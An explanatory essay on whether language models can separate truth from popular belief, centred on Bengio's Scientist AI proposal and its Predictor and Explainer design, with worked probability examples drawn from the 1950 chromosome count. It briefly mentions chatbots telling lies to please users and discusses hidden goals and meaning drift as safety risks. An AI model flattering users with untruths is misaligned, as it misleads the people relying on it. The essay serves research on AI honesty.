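A separate truth direction shows that a model represents some distinction between true claims and the beliefs of a given person, era or fictional world. There is fairly good evidence of this for facts that people know, at least in larger models and with carefully chosen training data. The direction may differ between kinds of falsehood. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* concludes that general truth directions exist alongside narrower ones, and that further training of chatbots separates lies told to please the user from other untruths.

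Researchers can test whether a probe tracks truth or the beliefs of Darwin's contemporaries because we now know that the aether they believed in does not exist. No labelled test can separate truth from what the best-informed people accept today, because it would need a statement that those people get wrong but the labellers have marked correctly.

The difference matters most when a probe disagrees with the experts. Mallen and colleagues point out that a probe can be useful without being more accurate than other sources, provided that it makes different errors. Suppose experts are right about 99 percent of some kind of claim, and a probe matches the labels on 98 percent of the known cases. If the probe is also right about 98 percent of the unknown cases, and its errors are independent of the experts' errors, then the probe will be right and the experts wrong on 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.98 percent of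 claims, and the reverse will hold on 0.02 × 0.99 = 1.98 percent. A disagreement therefore raises the probability that the experts are wrong from 1 percent to about 33 percent.

Now suppose that the probe tracks what experts accept and makes random slips on 2 percent of claims. It has the same record on the known cases, but when it disagrees with the experts, the probability that they are wrong stays at 1 percent. If a probe had marked 46 chromosomes as true in 1950, biologists would have had a strong reason to prepare better slides if it tracked truth, but no reason if it tracked expert opinion. They could not have worked out which kind of probe they had from its score on labelled statements.

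## Adding verified facts and marking who said what

In the popular-belief example, speakers repeat beliefs that are always true in model A and true 80 percent of the time in model B. No number of reports favours either model, but checking the beliefs against the world can distinguish the models. A single false belief rules out model A. If model B is right, the chance that ten beliefs checked at random are all true is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent.

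### What 100 checks establish

Suppose a researcher draws 100 popular beliefs at random from a long list, measures the facts, and finds that 80 of the beliefs are true. The reliability of popular belief is then about 0.80, with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04.

The true figure probably lies between 0.72 and 0.88, whereas the reports alone were consistent with any value from 0 to 1. Four times as many checks would halve the error.

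These checks measure how often popular belief is wrong, but they don't identify which unchecked beliefs are false. If 900 beliefs remain unchecked, about 180 of them are false. The learner gives each of the 900 a probability of 0.80, so it still sides with popular belief every time.

To overrule popular belief, the learner needs other speakers who sometimes disagree with it. In the earlier example there were three followers of popular belief and three experimenters, who were each right 80 percent of the time. From the reports alone, the learner could not tell the experimenters from readers of a rival textbook. Now it can check claims that all three followers affirm and all three experimenters deny. If the experimenters do respond to the world, the odds that such a claim is false are

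(0.2 × 0.8³) / (0.8 × 0.2³) = 16 to 1,

ignoring the small chance that all three followers slipped. About 94 percent of these claims should therefore turn out to be false, while readers of a rival textbook could produce any percentage. If the checks confirm the 94 percent, the learner can reject popular belief on similar disputed claims that nobody has checked. A few anchors can thus make it more accurate than the consensus.

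### Which claims get checked

All of this assumes that people err as often on the unchecked claims as on the checked ones. Suppose that only 300 of 1,000 claims can be checked at all, and that popular belief is right on 80 percent of those. If *r* is its reliability on the other 700, its reliability on the whole list is

0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7*r*,

which could be anything from 0.24 to 0.94. Checking all 300 removes the sampling error but leaves this range as wide as before.

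Checkable claims are seldom a random sample. If a researcher can check a claim, other people usually could too, and they may already have corrected the popular belief. Shared errors last longest where nobody can check them. In 1950 chemists could weigh a compound very accurately, but biologists could not yet spread out chromosomes well enough to count them reliably, so the reliability of textbook chemistry was a poor guide to whether the accepted chromosome count was right. Selection can also have the opposite effect, because researchers often check the claims they doubt, which makes popular belief look worse than it is.

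The availability of verified facts also depends on the subject. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, Yoshua Bengio said that mathematics, computer programs and scientific measurements are good sources of hard facts, but that for psychology, history and society there is usually only what people have claimed.

A researcher can partly correct for this. Suppose the 100 checked beliefs included 80 about physics, of which 72 were true, and 20 about psychology, of which 8 were true. If four fifths of the unchecked beliefs are about psychology, their expected reliability is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50, not 0.80. The standard error more than doubles, to 0.09, because the estimate now depends mainly on 20 checks. The researcher must also still assume that the checked beliefs about psychology are typical of the unchecked ones. Easy-to-hard training requires the same kind of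 assumption about hard claims.

### The Scientist AI proposal

Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal to develop an AI system whose training data separate verified facts from testimony. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the system as an AI that learns to explain human behaviour scientifically instead of imitating it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account and argues at length that such a system would not acquire goals of its own. This section covers the paper's account of how the system would learn what is true.

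Its core is a neural network called the Predictor, which takes a statement and some context and gives the probability that the statement is true. Training pushes this probability towards the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that follows from a prior and all the data. The prior might, for example, favour causal explanations with short descriptions.

Before training, a program would convert the raw text into two kinds of records, a step that Bengio and colleagues call *epistemic contextualization*. A *communication act* is a record that a source made a statement, usually with the place and date. A *factual observation* is a measured value, the output of a program, or a proven theorem.

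| Raw material | Record | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| "Hello!" | Yoshua Bengio said "Hello!" | communication act |
| "Red is the best color" | Yoshua Bengio said "Red is the best color" | communication act |
| A theory in a journal article | The article's authors stated the theory | communication act |
| A program's output | The program gives this output | factual observation |
| A proven theorem | The theorem is true | factual observation |

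The conversion turns sentences that may be false, or are neither true nor false, into true records. In doubtful cases, the program should record a communication act. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, called this conversion a "truthification pipeline".

Hypotheses use the same plain wording as factual observations, but their truth is a latent variable. A second component, the *Explainer*, proposes hypotheses that might account for a record, and the Predictor gives each a probability. Whenever a record contains the claim X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among its hypotheses. It need not treat X as likely, but the Predictor must assign X a probability.

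A user can then ask two kinds of question. According to Bengio, asking whether someone would say X gets much the same answer an ordinary language model would give, and asking whether X is true gets the system's own estimate. The Predictor would therefore contain an opinion model and, if the proposal works, a truth-tracker.

### One flat-earth claim from start to finish

Bengio and colleagues use an example from the Flat Earth Society's FAQ, where the society explains why things fall by claiming that the Earth "is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s²". The program records that the society made this statement in 2025. The Explainer must propose that the Earth really is accelerating upward. It might also propose that the society's members believe the Earth is flat and need to explain falling without gravity.

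The Predictor weighs these hypotheses against the rest of the data. A measurement of a dropped ball fits both, because the ball would approach the ground at 9.8 m/s² either way. But a flat disc accelerating as a whole can't explain why gravity is slightly stronger at the poles than at the equator, and it would be hard to reconcile with satellites. Suppose that such data put the odds against upward acceleration at a million to one, and that the society would publish this sentence with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.8 if it were false. The record then multiplies the odds in the sentence's favour by 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, which leaves them at about 889,000 to one against. The Predictor gives a probability close to 0 that the Earth is accelerating upward, and close to 1 that the society would say so.

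A falsehood that many people repeat is a harder test. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) imagine an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". They expect an ordinary model to start repeating it, while a model trained on converted data would only learn more about the people who write such things.

Converting the data is not enough to ensure this. If the Predictor treated every post as independent evidence with the same factor of 1.125, 118 posts would outweigh odds of a million to one. The Predictor has to learn that the posts have a common origin, so that further posts add almost nothing once it has accounted for the group. The names and dates in the records should help it learn this, much as information about common origins helped in Berti-Equille's test.

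Flat-earth claims are also an easy case, since so much other evidence contradicts them. When the interviewer from 80,000 Hours said that current models already reject most conspiracy theories, Bengio agreed but said they do absorb biases shared by most of the population. He expects his system to resist these better because it looks for explanations that fit the rest of its data. How well this works depends on how much of that data conflicts with the shared error.

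### The same process in 1950

If someone had converted the biological literature of 1950, Painter's paper and the studies that confirmed it would have become communication acts, and "human cells have 48 chromosomes" would have become a required hypothesis. The Explainer could have attributed the agreement on 48 to researchers' expectations and crowded slides, but nothing would have required it to, and few records supported that explanation.

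Hsu's counts of spleen cells show that measurements would not necessarily have helped. Hsu did count 48 chromosomes in 91 cells, but the statement "91 cells had 48 chromosomes" is almost certainly false, and a careless conversion could record it as a measured value. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that scientific observations may need their own wording because they can be noisy or even fraudulent.

The line between verified facts and communication acts is not always clear. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, though it is neither a single measurement nor a theorem, and elsewhere in the paper they treat scientific theories as communication acts. Whoever draws the line decides which statements the Predictor must treat as true. Bengio expects a small percentage of errors among the verified facts to make little difference. That is plausible if the errors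 are scattered, but less so if one mistake affects every fact of the same kind.

Bengio and colleagues call a prediction honest if it reflects the posterior, but they say the posterior itself can be wrong if the data are insufficient or the prior is bad. Their accuracy results hold with enough data and computation, and only for statements whose truth follows with certainty from the data. They note that most statements are not of this kind. For those, the system should give approximately the right probability given the data and the prior.

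In the popular-belief example, then, a perfect Scientist AI that started with equal probability on models A and B would give a unanimous claim a probability of 0.9 forever. Fornasiere and colleagues likewise explain that their system would average over theories that fit the data equally well. Averaging is better than being certain of the consensus, but the 0.9 comes from the prior.

### Are factual explanations more compact?

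The proposal rests on two premises that Bengio and colleagues say must be tested in any real system. One, *factual latent dominance* (Assumption 4.10 in their paper), is that with enough data, the best explanations will typically give facts about the world a central role, though they may also include communication acts.

They give three reasons. What people believe usually depends on how the world is. A single fact, such as a chemical compound having a certain property, can explain statements in many papers and languages, while the fact that one author asserted it explains much less. Facts also constrain one another, whereas two people can contradict each other and the records of what each said will both be true.

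These are good reasons to look for something that explains the individual statements, but a shared belief also explains them. "Chemists believe that the compound has this property" accounts for the same papers as compactly as "the compound has this property" does. The belief is also a fact about the world. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that what a person actually thinks is a property of the world, not a communication act. An explanation that mentioned only beliefs could therefore satisfy the premise as worded.

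Counting bits shows when it also pays to represent the truth. Take 1,000 yes/no claims on which popular belief is right 80 percent of the time. Storing what people believe takes 1,000 bits. Adding which claims are true takes another

−0.8 log 0.8 − 0.2 log 0.2 = 0.72 bits per claim,

and if people's statements depend only on the popular belief, this does not help to predict them. Now suppose the data also include error-free measurements. A model that stores only beliefs has to predict each measurement from the belief, at a cost of 0.72 bits every time. A model that also stores the truth can predict all the measurements exactly.

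| Measurements per claim | Bits needed with beliefs only | Bits needed with beliefs and truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,722 |
| 1 | 1,722 | 1,722 |
| 2 | 2,444 | 1,722 |
| 3 | 3,166 | 1,722 |

Representing the truth is useful once the truth has at least two recorded effects that don't pass through popular belief. These effects can be recorded outside the laboratory. If a claim about steel is false, bridges may collapse whatever engineers believe, and news reports of the collapses carry some information about the truth even though they are communication acts. The premise that such effects exist is therefore most plausible for subjects such as engineering and medicine, where false beliefs have visible consequences, and less plausible for the private motives of a long-dead king.

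Requiring "X is true" as a hypothesis ensures that the Predictor gives X a probability, but it doesn't change this count. If the truth of X had no recorded effects apart from what people believed, the data can't correct that probability. Krestnikov's small models are a further reason for caution, since they mostly didn't favor the truth over a single consistent false rule.

### Could "true" come to mean "accepted"?

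The other premise, *adequate natural language semantics* (Assumption 4.11), is that with enough data and computation, the Predictor will not confidently rule out the intended meaning of a statement in the factual wording unless the data justify it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that skill with language does not guarantee this.

A variable's name does not determine what a network uses it for. On a subject where the data contains only communication acts, the Predictor learns about "X is true" by using it to explain what people write, and whether people accept X predicts their writing best. Training could therefore make "X is true" mean "X is generally accepted", even if every claim is labelled correctly. The Predictor would then act as a human simulator even when answering questions in the factual wording.

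The verified facts rule out the simplest form of this failure, in which the Predictor takes "true" to mean "accepted" everywhere. Nobody has an opinion about the output of most computer programs before running them, so such a Predictor would predict the records of those outputs badly. But it could still learn to take "true" in its ordinary sense for programs and measurements, and to mean "accepted" for history, psychology and politics.

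Bengio and colleagues reply that many kinds of evidence constrain the meaning. The same claim appears in paraphrases and translations, implies some claims and contradicts others, and its truth may affect measurements. A hidden second meaning would make the model's description longer, so it would have to improve the model's predictions enough to make up for the added length.

The reply works only if this evidence somewhere shows a difference between what people accept and what is true. Consistency tests can't reveal that difference when people share a consistent error. In 1950, the evidence on the human chromosome count rarely revealed it either. Biologists in every language accepted 48, along with the paraphrase "24 pairs" and the implication that a sperm cell carries 24, and they rejected the correct count, 46. Most of their measurements also supported 48.

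A stronger defence is that the Predictor can represent acceptance separately from truth. If the Explainer proposes the hypothesis "Most biologists believe X", the Predictor can use it to explain what biologists write without changing the meaning of "X is true". Training then puts little pressure on "X is true" to mean that X is accepted. But on subjects without verified facts, there may also be little pressure towards the right meaning, which then depends on how the network generalises from mathematics, programs and measurements.

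Bengio expects it to generalise well because language is compositional. A system that understands "true" in one sentence and "jealous" in another should understand "it is true that someone was jealous". Tests of current models on belief and fact give this some support, but not in cases where the best-informed people are wrong.

### Would a failure be visible?

Bengio and colleagues say that where the meaning is poorly anchored, the system should express uncertainty or decline to answer. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that if the system failed to generalise to subjects without verified facts, he would expect it to give probabilities far from 0 and 1.

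That depends on how it fails. Suppose that in 1950 the probability that biologists accepted 48 was 0.99, but the evidence, properly weighed, gave it only a 0.60 probability of being true. A Predictor evenly divided between the two meanings would answer 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.60, or about 0.80. One that had settled on "accepted" would answer 0.99, with no sign that anything was wrong. The premise about meaning rules out the second case, so the expected lack of confidence is not a separate safeguard against the premise being false.

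After his 2025 talk, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out a drift in the meaning of the latent variables, although he had arguments against it. He suggested testing whether their meaning matches a normal language model's output. This would catch a variable whose meaning had become bizarre, but it would be less likely to catch a drift towards "accepted", because "true" may also mean "accepted" in a normal model's output.

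Bengio and colleagues propose further tests, such as comparing the Predictor's answers to "X" and "someone said X", rewording and translating claims, and asking about subjects on which the training data contain few verified facts. If the Predictor gave the same answer to "X" and "someone said X", it would be failing to distinguish whether a claim is true from whether someone made it. But a Predictor that consistently reported the consensus instead of the truth could pass many of these tests, since whether people generally accept a claim also differs from whether any one person made it.

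They describe the problem of eliciting latent knowledge as only partly solved. The Explainer has to put its hypotheses into words, and the probabilities of those hypotheses feed into the final answer, so an explanation that sounds good but does not support the conclusion should raise the training loss. But knowledge that the network cannot put into words could stay hidden. Bengio argued in his talk that this is acceptable for safety because, with enough data and computation, the system might leave out something it has learned but would not confidently assert a falsehood. His argument applies only to statements that follow with certainty from verified records, and in 1950 the number of chromosomes did not.

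Bengio's design avoids part of the difficulty in Friedl and colleagues' theorems. It treats an engineer's verdict on a program as a communication act, "the program is faulty" as a separate hypothesis, and a test run as a factual observation. Training therefore does not directly reward the system for repeating the engineer's mistake when asked whether the program is faulty. But if no run in the data reveals a certain kind of fault, "faulty" could still come to mean "what an engineer would reject".

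Bengio and colleagues add that a drift in meaning is dangerous only if the resulting mistakes combine to let a harmful plan through, which they argue is very unlikely by accident. This argument concerns hidden goals, and it may hold even if the system shares popular errors. It doesn't show that the system would recognise every danger, a question they explicitly leave open. If everyone wrongly believed a chemical to be harmless, and no record suggested otherwise, an honest Predictor with no goals could approve its release.

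### Learning causes from records

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on an online forum, objects that more data would not be enough for the system to find the right causal explanations. If two things occur together, either may cause the other, both may have a common cause, or the pattern may come from how the data were selected. According to the post, nobody can tell which explanation is right without making causal assumptions or acting on the world, but the proposed Predictor learns from a fixed set of records.

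This is a problem of identifiability, and Bengio and colleagues accept a mild form of it. They note that their causal models can't determine whether an object's mass in kilograms causes its mass in pounds or the reverse. That ambiguity is harmless, but it would be harmful to leave open whether a drug cures patients or recovering patients are more likely to take it.

But the records can include experiments that other people have done. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the system could learn from any agent's actions and their observed consequences. If the data from a randomised trial are genuine, someone who reads them can answer the question about the drug as surely as the doctor who ran the trial. The objection is therefore strongest where nobody has intervened, or where the only record of the experiment is the experimenter's own account.

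A commenter on the post suggests filling the gap by assuming that causes generally come before their effects and that people are usually right when they use causal language. The second assumption would help a great deal, because texts are full of words like "cures" and "prevents". But it treats testimony about causes as mostly true, which is the same kind of assumption that resolves the label swap. It would also lead the learner to accept any causal mistake that most people share.

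If the records leave two theories equally plausible, the Predictor would not search for new evidence. Bengio suggests that a separate program could use the Predictor's probabilities to estimate which experiment would be most informative. People could then carry it out. In 1950, a system that gave even a modest probability to crowded slides as the explanation for the count of 48 chromosomes might have recommended a better way of spreading them.

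### Evidence so far

In the July 2026 version of their paper, Bengio and colleagues specify what the text conversion must achieve but give no finished algorithm. They leave empirical tests of the converted data to future work. Fornasiere and colleagues had written in March that the work was under way.

The closest experiment described so far is by Krasheninnikov and colleagues. It suggests that a network can use source markers during training, but the markers did not distinguish facts from statements, and the experiment did not test a reliable source against a popular error.

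Bengio described two kinds of experiment to 80,000 Hours. LawZero could train small models (under about 10 billion parameters) from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same underlying text. It could also continue training a larger existing model on converted data, which costs much less but gives up the mathematical guarantees. The researchers would measure whether the models become more honest and whether they lose ability. Bengio said that loss of ability had already proved tricky to measure, since the benchmark scores of most open models fell after a little further training on any data, probably because the models had been fitted too closely to the benchmarks.
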